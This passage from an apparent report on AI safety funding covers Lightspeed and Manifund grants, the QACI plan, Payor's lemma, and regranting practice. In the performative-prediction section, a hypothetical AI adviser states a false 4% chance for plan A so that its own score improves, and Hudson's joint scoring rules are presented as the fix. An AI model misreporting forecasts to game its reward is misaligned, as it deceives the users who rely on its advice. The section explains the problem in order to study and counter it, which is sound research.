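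Leake and Persson had several defences. The formula counts only the matches closest in time, so a real answer written within the week would be counted instead of a forgery made centuries later. People could use signatures that were too hard for the AI to compute, for example because they required a quantum computer and the AI had only an ordinary one. A bargaining rule called Rose could replace the average and make threats less effective. Leake still wanted a physicist to check whether quantum mechanics would let alien AIs forge any file, and had not yet worked out what to do if somebody launched a dangerous AI during the imagined week.

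Even with the right file, the plan depends on choosing the right person. One reader asked what would happen if that person were Sam Bankman-Fried or Mao Zedong. The post's author was 60% confident that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. The reader would not have trusted even their own values with so much power, and preferred a social process that most people had reason to trust. Better mathematics would not settle this disagreement, because even a flawless formula would give one person's reflections authority over everyone else.

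Another reader wanted a plan that could start with a weak AI and gradually become more ambitious. Orthogonal replied that QACI now scored actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker AI could output something modest, such as a textbook or advice on reducing the danger. This is an improvement, but even the weaker AI would still have to guess what a person would conclude after an enormous amount of thought.

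The $713,000 grant was a large bet on a small group whose work few people had examined, and an evaluator had little to judge besides the argument. The character who presents the plan, apparently speaking for Leake, has no education in mathematics and is doing the work because hardly anyone else will. One reader of the founding announcement regretted that so few people had commented and found the posts hard to get into.

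The two long accounts of QACI remain Orthogonal's main public output. They appear to predate Lightspeed's decisions, so the grant probably did not pay for them. It is hard to tell what the grant did pay for, since Orthogonal treated unlisted posts as a reasonable default. *The QACI alignment plan*, an index of Orthogonal's work, says the research appears mainly on the organisation's own website. QACI is not among the nine theoretical agendas listed in Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, so few people are probably working on it today, although the survey could have missed a group that publishes so cautiously. It is unclear whether Orthogonal still operates.

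### Payor's lemma

If James Payor received the $266,000, the evaluators could look at a result that was much easier to check. The result concerns programs that can read each other's source code and must choose whether to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A cautious program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Two such programs seem stuck, like donors in funder chicken.

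Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, lets the two programs cooperate. It applies to any proof system strong enough to describe its own proofs. If the system can prove "if x is provable, then x is true", it can prove x. Let x be "both programs cooperate". If x is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove x, and the programs cooperate.

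The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs an extra sentence that refers to its own provability. Payor found a lemma that avoids the need for one. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published the lemma in early 2023 in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, crediting Payor. By Critch's count, the proof of group cooperation takes about six lines of logic instead of about 18.

Write ⊢ x for "the system proves x", and □x for the statement, inside the system, that x is provable. As Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, states it, the lemma is:

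If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof uses two standard rules. If the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable. And if "p implies q" and p are both provable, then q is provable.

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x). This is true by ordinary logic, because if x is true, then anything implies it.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the two rules.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
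4. ⊢ □x → x. This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x). The system has just proved line 4, so it can prove that line 4 is provable.
6. ⊢ x. This follows from lines 5 and 3.

Critch explains the lemma with a group of people, where x means that everyone cooperates. He calls the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever somebody can verify that it will (□x → x). The assumption in line 3 is that people cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. By the lemma, this policy is enough to ensure that everyone cooperates.

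Critch used the lemma to prove that three agents will all cooperate if each one joins in whenever it can prove that the group is trustworthy. They could also succeed by each looking for a proof that the other two will cooperate, but that proof is longer because the first agent has to reason about what the second believes about the third.

A reader offered a second proof using possible worlds, where □x is true in a world if x is true in every world "visible" from it. The proof assumes that x and □(□x → x) are equivalent. If x is false in some world, then by the equivalence a second world, visible from the first, has □x true and x false. Since x is false in the second world, the same reasoning gives a third world, visible from the second, where x is false. But □x is true in the second world, so x must be true in the third, which is a contradiction. A commenter on Critch's post also asked whether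 there was a version that academics could cite.

An evaluator who knows some logic could check all this in an afternoon, but judging its importance is harder. The programs in the theorem reason by formal proof, and nobody can predict a trained neural network's choices from its code that way. The approach also has a limitation within logic. A program that cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate will defect against an opponent that always defects, but its own proof system can't prove this. Such a proof would show that the system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. A stricter program that cooperates only with opponents that refuse to be exploited would therefore need a stronger proof system to recognise them.

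The most promising extension replaces proof with probability, since real agents are rarely certain about each other. Löb's theorem fails in theories where a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own beliefs. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* pointed out in November 2023 that Payor's lemma holds in even the weakest of the standard logics of this kind. A probabilistic version might allow cooperation between agents that are only fairly sure of each other, but LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, edited in May 2026, still describes that version only as a possibility.

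New posts about the lemma continued to appear until at least March 2026. One commenter still thought there was something important in it but had not had much success explaining why. Payor published five related constructions of his own in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (March 2023). That post and the lemma both came out before Lightspeed opened, so they may help explain the grant but can't be counted as its results. The list doesn't include a purpose for the award, and nothing public connects later work to the grant.

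### ALTER and ACS

ALTER, which received $339,900, housed Vanessa Kosoy's research group. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems and defines what it means for one agent to be aligned with another. Many theorems about learning assume that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the learner considers, but a real agent is much smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it.

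Kosoy's approach allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result across that set. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 60%. Going out without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains, and taking an umbrella is worth 5 either way. Without the umbrella, the expected value is 6 at a 20% chance of rain and −2 at 60%, so the worst case is −2. The agent therefore takes the umbrella, which guarantees a value of 5 whatever the exact probability of rain. Kosoy hopes to prove similar guarantees for agents that learn over long periods.

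Lightspeed also funded QACI, which drew on this group's work. Kosoy's agenda includes a proposal called PreDCA, in which an AI looks through possible universes for the agent that did most to bring it into existence, checks that this is the human user, and then pursues that user's goals. Leake borrowed PreDCA's ideas of searching the universe from the outside and relying on a person in the AI's past. The Rose bargaining rule came from a researcher known as Diffractor, who also belongs to Kosoy's circle. Leake nevertheless expected Kosoy's agenda to take too long and thought its most useful contribution would be to inspire QACI.

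The learning-theoretic work has the clearest later record of the eight. ALTER (2025) reported in its mid-2025 update that Kosoy and her team had become a separate organisation with new funding, although ALTER still gave them some administrative support. Diffractor had presented a paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, where specialists outside AI safety could judge the mathematics. Shallow Review lists six papers for the agenda. The 2023 award was general support for ALTER, so some of it may have gone to other work, and the conference paper is better evidence of the group's progress than of what the grant achieved.

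ACS studies alignment in systems of many agents. Most theory starts with one agent and one goal, but companies, governments and groups of cooperating AI systems have members with their own goals. An AI assistant could serve every employee of a company faithfully while the company did something none of them wanted. A theory of such systems would have to explain when a group of agents behaves like a single agent, and how the group's goals relate to those of its members.

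Lightspeed gave ACS $231,500 through Epistea, a Czech non-profit, and the SFF added $12,000. Lightspeed also gave Epistea $229,000 for itself, and if some of that supported ACS, the group's share was larger. A separate row called "Acs Base Rate Forecast" is probably unrelated, since the spelling suggests that Acs is a surname. The money for ACS, like ALTER's, was general support, so no particular result can be credited to it.

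### The missing reasons

Someone compiling a record of who had funded what in AI safety could not find a list of grants on Lightspeed's website. Habryka replied that Lightspeed should have published one, but that this had seemed less urgent once the SFF had included the grants in its own list. He added that a retrospective might come out soon, but neither that nor the promised announcement seems to have appeared.

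None of Lightspeed's five evaluators appears to have explained the theory grants since, and confidentiality does not seem to be the reason. The SFF lets its evaluators publish their own figures and comments as long as they protect applicants' privacy and the identities of colleagues who asked for anonymity. Lightspeed's evaluators may have worked under different rules, but Habryka told applicants from the start that evaluations might become public.

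The SFF's list shows disagreement only by an asterisk beside any grant that an evaluator wants to disown publicly. No grant in this round has one. That could mean that nobody objected strongly to Orthogonal or the others, but the rule refers to the SFF's evaluators, not Lightspeed's.

The closest thing to a published reason for backing Orthogonal came from a reader of its founding announcement who donated $15,000. The reader had at first dismissed the organisation, expecting it to get stuck in the same way as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After reading the more important posts, they still gave it "a pretty low chance of making a difference", but thought its ideas were unusual enough to pursue.

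## How does a Manifund regrantor make a grant?

A Manifund regrantor can recommend a grant without persuading anyone else, but has to explain it in public. No panel scores the proposal, and no software divides the money. Manifund's launch announcement and its later rules describe the procedure:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among chosen regrantors, or lets Manifund divide it.
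2. The money appears as a balance on each regrantor's page. Regrantors can pass it on to projects but can't withdraw it.
3. Someone who needs money posts a project on the website. Manifund expected most grants to start with a conversation between this person and a regrantor.
4. The regrantor offers an amount and writes a comment explaining why. Other regrantors and members of the public can add money.
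5. Manifund checks that the project is genuine, legal and consistent with its charitable mission.
6. Manifund puts the money in the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

In 2023 Manifund expected most grants to take less than two weeks. Manifund (2025) later reported that an urgent grant could reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation. Under its March 2025 rules, Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but expects to defer often to the regrantor's judgement. A regrantor convinced by an obscure piece of theory therefore doesn't need a second opinion on the research.

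### What the comments reveal

On its website, Manifund asks regrantors for the points in a project's favour, their reservations, how they chose the amount and any conflicts of interest. One regrantor who funded an office for AI safety work in Sydney wrote that they doubted the city had enough strong researchers or new organisations to justify an office of that size. They paid the full amount anyway because it was fairly small and the organisers urgently needed to secure the space for two months. They also disclosed that they were Australian and had personal and professional ties to the field there, and that the applicant had recently invited them to speak at a conference.

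An outsider can dispute that decision on specific grounds, which nobody can do with Lightspeed's grants. Other comments are much less informative. In February 2026, five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which researches how society should handle superintelligent AI. Manifund's dashboard includes comments from three of them but no reasons from the two who gave least, $10,000 and $5,000. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gave $200,000, began his comment by saying he had asked Forethought to apply. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $25,000 to Lightcone and admitted that this was outside the research on deceptive AI he had meant to fund.

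Publishing everything also puts some applicants off. Manifund sends people with sensitive proposals to other funders, such as the LTFF and the SFF. A reader of the launch announcement pointed out that applicants with unusual names had more to lose than those with common ones, since anyone searching for their name would find the application. Austin Chen estimated a roughly 30% chance that Manifund would change its approach within a year, but its rules in March 2025 still made all grant information public.

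### Who paid, and who chose the regrantors

In May 2023, Manifund met the anonymous donor it calls D. D liked the Future Fund's model and wanted to choose the regrantors. According to Manifund's review of 2023, D's five nominees shared $1.4 million, up to about $400,000 each. They were Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume of the AI company Anthropic, Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later became an investor.

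Manifund thought five regrantors were too few, so it chose 11 more and gave each a budget of about $50,000. It funded these budgets itself, mainly from a general support grant from the SFF, so some of Tallinn's money probably reached projects through Manifund as well as Lightspeed. Manifund also had money left from $500,000 that the Future Fund had given it for another programme, but it planned not to use that for regranting because of the ethical questions about FTX.

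Manifund picked some people with little or no grantmaking experience, reasoning that senior grantmakers could usually find money for a good project anyway. In the first week after the launch, 15 people applied for budgets and two got them, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (week 1)*. Regrantors who joined by applying included Joel Becker, an economist by training, and Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme for alignment researchers.

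| Year | Money for regrants | Source | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.4 million | Donor D | 5, nominated by D |
| 2023 | $400,000 | Manifund, mainly from an SFF grant | 11, chosen by Manifund |
| 2024 | $1.5 million planned, about $1.2 million spent | Undisclosed | Mainly AI safety specialists |
| 2025 | $2.1 million, of which $2.0 million spent | Undisclosed | 13 |
| 2026 | $2 million minimum, $5 million target | Fundraising under way | 10–15, or 35 at the target |

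The 2024 plan comes from Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, an application for operating money. The estimate of $1.2 million is the $5.1 million on the dashboard minus about $1.9 million for 2023 and $2.0 million for the 2025 cycle. D was open to renewing the programme after the first year and may have paid for the second, but Manifund has not said so.

Manifund had raised $2.25 million for 2025 when it announced its first ten regrantors for the year. It asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs, which probably explains why the dashboard shows a slightly smaller budget. Manifund looked for regrantors with good judgement, about five hours a month to spare and contacts in parts of the field that other funders covered poorly. It mostly avoided existing grantmakers. One exception was Aidan O'Gara, whose employer, the philanthropic adviser Longview, rarely considered grants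 below $200,000.

Half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for about $6,000 or less, while ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about 40% of the money. Kidd and Chen together made nearly half of the grants. Three of the first ten regrantors, including O'Gara, made none, though they may have withdrawn before they had a budget. The July 2026 copy of the dashboard shows 22 regrantors and 201 projects across all years.

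For 2026, Manifund wanted at least $2 million and aimed for $5 million. It later named 34 people it hoped to recruit, including Habryka. At $50,000 each, their budgets would total $1.7 million. Manifund still described the $2 million as money it might raise, so it had evidently not reached its minimum by then.

### The case for letting one person decide

Manifund mainly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Each person knows of a few exceptional opportunities through their work and friends, but a full-time grantmaker eventually runs out of these and has to fund weaker projects. Giving a budget to another expert is also easier than hiring and training one. One donor, Lajara, preferred regranting to committee-run funds because nobody has found an AI safety project that can use money as predictably as distributing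 mosquito nets. He planned to choose a regrantor every three to four months after looking at their recent grants.

The argument depends on regrantors knowing about projects that other funders have missed. In 2023 most regrantors lived in the United States, many around San Francisco, and Rachel Weinberg was disappointed to have hardly any British ones. A reader warned that people with similar contacts would find similar projects. One regrantor replied that living in Latin America had "basically no effect" on what he funded. Becker had expected his wide professional network to help him find grants, but he wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he had been "pretty wrong" about his advantage.

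A regrantor can make a grant quickly. In 2023, the alignment researcher Ethan Perez told Aschenbrenner that a lack of computing power was holding up several projects he was mentoring. Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 a couple of days later, and another $200,000 two months after that, when he had seen the projects' progress. A committee could also have paid in two instalments, but it would probably have taken longer to send the first.

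Small early grants are supposed to work like the first investment in a start-up, where the investor's name can matter as much as the money. Manifund's favourite examples include $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which Google DeepMind and Anthropic later used in interpretability research, and $7,200 that Becker gave Rob Long for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long later founded an organisation that raised more than $2 million. Manifund picked these successes for a fundraising post after asking the AI system Claude to rank its past grants. It had about 200 projects to choose from, so a few striking successes would be likely even if most grants had achieved little.

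### Manifund's review of its own grants

Richardson (2025), then a new member of Manifund's staff, gave a less flattering account in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. He picked three grants he thought excellent and three he thought poorly suited to regranting, and described his opinions as low-confidence. The excellent grants went to Timaeus, the newsletter ChinaTalk and the 2024 edition of Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research. They totaled about $189,000, while the poor fits totaled $550,000.

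| Recipient | Regrantor | Amount | Richardson's main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, for a test of AI models | Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Little public information, and the test might help companies improve their models |
| CAIS, for a publication on AI safety | Hendrycks | $250,000 | The regrantor ran CAIS |
| SaferAI, which researches AI risk management | Gleave | $100,000 | Inexperienced managers were expanding it quickly |

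Chen added that these were large grants, each from a single, extremely busy regrantor, to established organisations that already had plenty of money. He still thought some of the recipients were amazing and deserved more. But he worried that donors could give to well-known organisations directly, so Manifund had to show that regrantors moved money to projects that would otherwise go without it.

Gleave defended the SaferAI grant by arguing that SaferAI was one of very few organisations working on AI policy in the European Union that had gained any influence, and the only one he could think of in France. He added that it couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy, so it had few other possible funders. His defence is a good answer to the charge that SaferAI had enough funders, but it doesn't address Richardson's concern about its managers.

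Chen also thought it could be right for a regrantor to put a whole budget into one project, and that an experienced organisation might use an extra dollar better than a new one. He saw a different problem with grants that several regrantors liked, citing a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research, which everyone thought were obviously good but nobody was sure they should pay for. Manifund had to step in over Apollo, and its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* describes coordinating a joint grant from Hume, Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency fund. Giving regrantors separate budgets can therefore cause the same delay that Habryka complained of among donors.

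Shallow Review is a better example of a small grant attracting other money. Its co-author Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000. Nanda and Kidd gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 after one of its staff saw the project in a Manifund post, and other donors gave $12,000. In a 2026 post, Manifund credits Open Philanthropy with funding "the rest", which overstates its share. Nanda was less convinced than Richardson that the grant had been particularly good.

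The next cycle only partly followed the review's advice. Lightcone was well established when four regrantors gave it $135,000 in 2025 and early 2026. But an organisation's age is a poor guide to whether it needs a regrantor. Two of the four explained that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders, much as Gleave had argued for SaferAI.

### Too little time to spend the money

Manifund found in its first year that D's nominees made fewer grants than the regrantors with small budgets, and talked less with other regrantors. The nominees had excellent judgement but were in demand elsewhere, and even $400,000 was too little to justify spending much time looking for projects. Hubinger, the main exception, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget.

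Becker made eight grants totalling $51,000. Commenting as joel_bkr, he estimated that such a process would take 59 hours, with a range of 42 to 85, if he spent only as much time as he thought sensible. At that rate, about $860 of grants per hour, granting $400,000 would take around 460 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work. The regrantors were volunteers, and a busy person can save most of that time by making one large grant to an organisation they already trust, which is the pattern Chen noticed.

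Much of D's money was still unspent in December 2023. Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended so many grants in the last couple of weeks that Manifund ran out of money. It had to reject two grants it would normally have approved, and apologised to the applicants. Manifund concluded that the regrantors could probably have found slightly better projects earlier, or at least paid the same ones sooner, and that a deadline for spending their budgets had encouraged them to wait.

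Smaller budgets should help. Five hours a month is 60 hours a year, almost exactly Becker's estimate, though the starting budget in 2025 was about twice what he had spent. Manifund still defends inviting busy people, because they can come across good projects through their jobs. Chen also openly gave another reason, that famous regrantors make it easier to raise money.

### Conflicts of interest

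The first dispute was over budgets for Manifund's own staff. Chen and Weinberg, who had married the month before, each had $50,000 to grant. An anonymous reader of the launch announcement objected that Weinberg was young and had no record as a grantmaker, and asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had been uncomfortable with the idea. But making grants herself had helped her improve the website, and she thought the money would otherwise have stayed in a bank account.

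Another reader suggested that $10,000, or play money, would have been enough to test the site. Chen replied that $10,000 was roughly the size of a single grant. Someone with grantmaking experience added that applicants would answer questions differently if they knew the money was imaginary. Both points justify giving staff real money, but a few small grants could probably have revealed most of the website's faults.

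A third reader thought the anonymous donor was the one entitled to object, and Weinberg said that Manifund had told its main donor in advance. But the $50,000 budgets came mainly from the SFF's general support grant, so the donor's consent does not fully answer the complaint.

Regrantors can also give to projects they are involved in. Manifund's earlier rules allowed this with extra scrutiny, and the March 2025 version limits it to "certain circumstances" and generally forbids regrantors from paying their own salaries. The clearest case is Hendrycks's $250,000 grant to CAIS. Richardson argued that a donor who valued Hendrycks's own work could give to CAIS directly, while one who valued his judgement would want him to find projects elsewhere. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He thought a fairer example would be his earlier grant for WMDP, a test of dangerous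 knowledge in AI models, because it was similar and people could already judge the results. Manifund now counts WMDP among its best grants.

Subtler conflicts are harder to avoid because they come from the same relationships that give a regrantor private knowledge. Hubinger had mentored Timaeus's co-founder Jesse Hoogland, and Gleave had mentored a researcher to whom he gave $10,500, which was how they knew the recipients were capable. Manifund encourages such grants, and has said it would rather see Hubinger fund the people he mentors at MATS than MATS itself. An outsider can learn about the relationship from the comments, but has little way to check whether the regrantor would have thought as highly of a stranger with the same proposal.

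Manifund itself had financial ties to people in the programme. In 2023 it lent $300,000 each to Lightcone and to Abramovitch's trading firm, while Abramovitch was one of its regrantors. It disclosed both loans in its annual review and profited from both.

### The application to Lightspeed

Within hours of announcing its programme, Manifund asked Lightspeed for $500,000 to give budgets to "5-20 offbeat individuals". In *Manifund Regranting Program*, Chen explained that he wanted to pick people less established than the existing regrantors, perhaps with no connection to effective altruism. About $300,000 would go to new regrantors, an average of only $15,000 each if there were 20. Another $150,000 would top up the budgets of those who did well, and $50,000 would pay for operations.

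Chen shared Habryka's view that funding was too slow and centralised. He hoped to move about $10 million by the end of the year, five times what Manifund managed. He also thought that finding three or four people who later became full-time grantmakers might justify the programme's whole cost. But he acknowledged that the proposal might be outside Lightspeed's scope and offered to approach Tallinn directly instead.

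Lightspeed turned down Manifund's pitch. Manifund's review of 2023 lists it among the failed attempts to raise money, and the SFF's list of Lightspeed grants has no entry for it. Neither source gives a reason. Lightspeed's evaluators may have seen little point in paying a second organisation to choose grantmakers when their own round had far more good applications than it could fund. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application*, which asked for money to expand regranting, also failed.

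Manifund tried a version of the idea anyway with its 11 small budgets, which it rated eight out of ten, against seven for D's larger ones. The regrantors with small budgets supported 41 grants with $400,000, while D's $1.4 million supported 15. The ratings are Manifund's opinion of its own choices, but they suggest that the applicants Lightspeed declined to back would at least have used their budgets.

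### Regrantors who spend their own money

In 2026 Manifund began inviting people to become regrantors by contributing at least $50,000 of their own money. It especially hoped that employees of AI companies, who had been some of its best regrantors and were now much richer, would fund part of their own budgets.

Such donors could give without Manifund, but many charitable accounts pay only registered charities, so a theorist working alone would first have to find an organisation willing to receive the grant. Manifund takes on that role, arranges the grant agreement and transfers the money. It also handles loans and investments, and any proceeds return to the regrantor's account for further grants. One regrantor, Jueyan Zhang, lent $400,000 to the research group Ink & Switch through Manifund.

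A self-funded regrantor has no outside donor who can cut their budget after a poor year. Manifund still wants them to publish their reasons for making grants so that other funders can see which projects have support and which still need money.

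## Which theory projects did regrantors choose, and what reasons did they give?

In the April 2025 to June 2026 cycle, Manifund's regrantors gave about $175,000 to six speculative theory projects, or 9% of the $2.0 million they spent. Lightspeed gave theory twice that share of its funding and ten times as much money. The Manifund amounts are rounded and come from its dashboard.

| Project | Regrantor | Date | Amount |
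|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal research and interventions | Thomas Larsen | June 2025 | $30,000 |
| Acausal research and interventions | Lauren Mangla | June 2025 | $30,000 |
| Acausal research and interventions | Ryan Kidd | July 2025 | $10,000 |
| Acausal research and interventions | Thomas Larsen | January 2026 | $10,000 |
| Synthesizing Standalone World-Models | Thomas Larsen | November 2025 | $40,000 |
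| PIBBSS | Gavin Leech | December 2025 | $25,000 |
| Groundless Alignment Residency | Richard Ngo | October 2025 | $15,000 |
| Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics | Gavin Leech | May 2025 | $10,000 |
| Ambitious AI Alignment Seminar | Richard Ngo | March 2026 | $5,000 |
| Total | | | $175,000 |

The 9% figure overstates the share spent on theory, because several of these projects are only partly theory. The acausal team runs experiments on language models, and PIBBSS, which brings academics from other fields into AI safety, also supports empirical work. Judging by their names, the residency and the seminar fund people to learn or work together, not a particular piece of research. The acausal and world-models projects alone account for 6% of the cycle's spending.

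A wider definition of theory could include two more grants. Neel Nanda and Austin Chen gave about $12,000 to "Systems that 'give a damn'", which is partly philosophical, and Kidd gave $2,000 to a seminar series called Guaranteed Safe AI. Including both changes the share only slightly, to just over 9%. In the same cycle, two regrantors gave $100,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI.

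Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, gave $80,000 of the $100,000 he granted to theory, which was nearly half of all the theory money. Only four of the other 13 regrantors gave anything to the six projects. If Larsen had funded other work instead, theory's share would have been below 5%. Whoever picks Manifund's regrantors therefore also largely decides how much theory it funds.

### An early grant with a finished result

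The easiest theory grant to assess is a single $33,000 donation that Rubi Hudson, an economics PhD student at the University of Toronto, received through Manifund in 2023. It was for research on performative prediction, in which a forecast influences the event it is about.

Suppose someone asks an AI adviser how likely each of two plans is to succeed. The true chances are 70% for plan A and 5% for plan B. The adviser loses points equal to the squared gap between its forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest adviser's expected loss is 0.21 if the user chooses A but only about 0.05 if the user chooses B, because B's failure is easier to predict. The adviser can therefore improve its score by claiming A has a 4% chance. The user then picks B, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false because A is never tried.

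Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* removes this incentive by making two advisers compete. Each adviser's reward is its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, they tie whichever plan the user chooses, so neither gains by steering the user towards B. If one claims 4% for A and the user acts on the other's more optimistic forecast, the dishonest adviser loses by about 0.44 points on average.

In a final report on the grant, Hudson listed proofs that only a zero-sum contest of this kind gives the right incentives and that the method still works when the user averages the forecasts. In small experiments, competition trained the manipulation out of a model faster than an alternative method did. Hudson had also hoped to cover advisers with different private information, but did not manage it and came to doubt that a realistic solution exists.

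The work took much longer than planned. Hudson had counted on junior volunteers to run the experiments, got nothing usable from them and blamed himself for relying on them. He then had to learn enough machine learning to run the experiments himself. The grant still paid for a result that others can check, and AAAI, a large AI conference, published it. In 2026 donors gave $62,750 through Manifund to a follow-on project called Principled Agents.

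Another 2023 grant, probably the $10,500 from Adam Gleave, paid for teaching material on singular learning theory, the mathematics behind developmental interpretability. The reasons were that many alignment researchers had just become interested in the subject and a good introduction would save them time. The applicant had also already studied it for a master's thesis, collected a database of papers and taught extensively. Funding an introduction is much less risky than funding new theory, because an introduction can be useful even to people who then decide that the theory is wrong.

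### PIBBSS as insurance

Kidd gave PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) $25,000 in 2024, before Leech's grant in the table. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd (2024) explained that he saw the basic research it supports mainly as insurance. One common plan for AI safety is to build a system just capable and trustworthy enough to help researchers solve the rest of the problem. Kidd thought basic research might be critical if that plan failed, if AI abilities jumped suddenly, or if there was more time left than he expected.

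Kidd also valued PIBBSS for the people it trains. MATS, the programme he co-directs, calls researchers "Connectors" if they link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought Connectors needed 12 to 24 months to develop, but MATS lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and selects people who suit its mentors' existing interests.

Kidd named three people as evidence that PIBBSS could find such people. Adam Shai studied the inner workings of AI models using computational mechanics, which examines what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. Martín Soto worked on whether an agent should make decisions as if it had not yet learned certain mathematical facts. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, proposed using tort law to make AI companies liable for long-term harm. The three projects are varied, but only Soto's is mainly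 speculative theory in the sense used here.

Kidd listed several reservations. He had not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants. He suspected that his money would make little difference because PIBBSS had a large budget and a good record. He therefore gave only the minimum the project had asked for and left time for others to contribute. He also worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability, and urged it to "embrace the weird".

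Nora Ammann, who had led PIBBSS until that June, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its concrete research results after two years. She said many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but led nowhere, because nothing forced researchers to turn them into claims about a real system. She wanted roughly 10–15% of each group of fellows to do empirical machine learning, and thought PIBBSS might lose its character above 20%. A recent mentor who worked on interpretability suggested 10–20%, so the drift that worried Kidd involved a small minority of places.

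Commenters also disagreed about what counts as feedback. PIBBSS's research director, Lucas Teixeira, favoured quick tests on today's AI systems. Adam Scholl doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had worked that way, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit someone like them. Teixeira thought it would, and suspected that Carnot and Shannon had benefited from the practical technology of their day. Both agreed that new fields need some contact with evidence. A funder still has to decide how many years a theorist can go without it. Past successes can be cited to support either a short or a long wait, partly because people remember the theorists who succeeded.

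### World-models that people can read

Larsen's largest single grant went to Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher who had worked on alignment since 2022, mostly with LTFF money. On the project's Manifund page, Ruthenis supposes that no safety method developed for language models will work on a superintelligent AI. If so, there may be too little time and too few researchers to solve alignment directly. Ruthenis instead wants to build a detailed model of the world that has no goals and that people can read like a very large computer program. People could search it for solutions, such as methods for reading neural networks or increasing human intelligence.

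The plan relies on a claim about the universe, which comes from a research programme on "natural abstractions". Take a hundred tosses of a bent coin. Each toss gives some information about the others, because all of them reflect how bent the coin is. Once someone knows the coin's bias, the other tosses provide no further help in predicting the next one. If x₁ to xₙ are the tosses and Λ is the bias, then:

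P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

Any large batch of tosses is enough to estimate Λ, so the same information appears many times. Ruthenis thinks molecules relate to a cell, and people to a nation, in a similar way. The high-level description consists of what the low-level parts have in common, and the world has this structure whether or not anyone looks for it.

A good compression program should discover such structure, because storing shared information once takes less space than repeating it. The proposal is therefore to compress a huge, varied set of data into the shortest possible description, and to measure length in a language people already understand, such as Python. If M is the model and D is the data, the aim is to minimise:

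L(M) + L(D | M)

Here L(M) is the length of the model and L(D | M) is the length of whatever the model leaves unexplained. The best description might use strange new concepts, but it would have to define them in Python first. Defining them as an opaque neural network would make the description much longer, because every number in the network would have to be listed. Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to be chains of small steps that a patient person could follow.

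Ruthenis argues that the search is feasible partly because any general-purpose programming language can be translated into any other with a fixed amount of extra code. That result limits the extra length of a description, but the difficulty here is the time it takes to find one. Ruthenis's stronger argument is that human brains build useful models of the world with moderate computing power, and people can explain much of what they know in simple steps. They can't explain all of it, though, since most people can recognise a friend's face but could not write down how they do it.

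Ruthenis divides the work into three problems:

1. Given many examples of the same kind of system, find the abstraction that describes it. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed, and John Wentworth and David Lorell are working on this part.
2. Recognise a familiar abstraction when it appears in different data. The front page of an online newspaper, for example, describes different events each day. Ruthenis has a concept for this but no formal definition.
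3. Sort raw data into sets of comparable examples. Ruthenis has only preliminary ideas.

These problems also depend on each other, because finding abstractions requires comparable examples, and recognising that examples are comparable requires already knowing some abstractions. Ruthenis still hopes to finish in three to five years and thinks under a decade is realistic. If AI progresses faster than that, Ruthenis expects AI systems that are very good at mathematics to do much of the remaining theory, provided someone has stated the problems formally by then.

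The project could also be unsafe, because a process powerful enough to build the model might develop goals, or the model might contain simulated agents that have them. Ruthenis thinks both risks are avoidable, but would consider curtailing the project if avoiding them turned out harder than expected.

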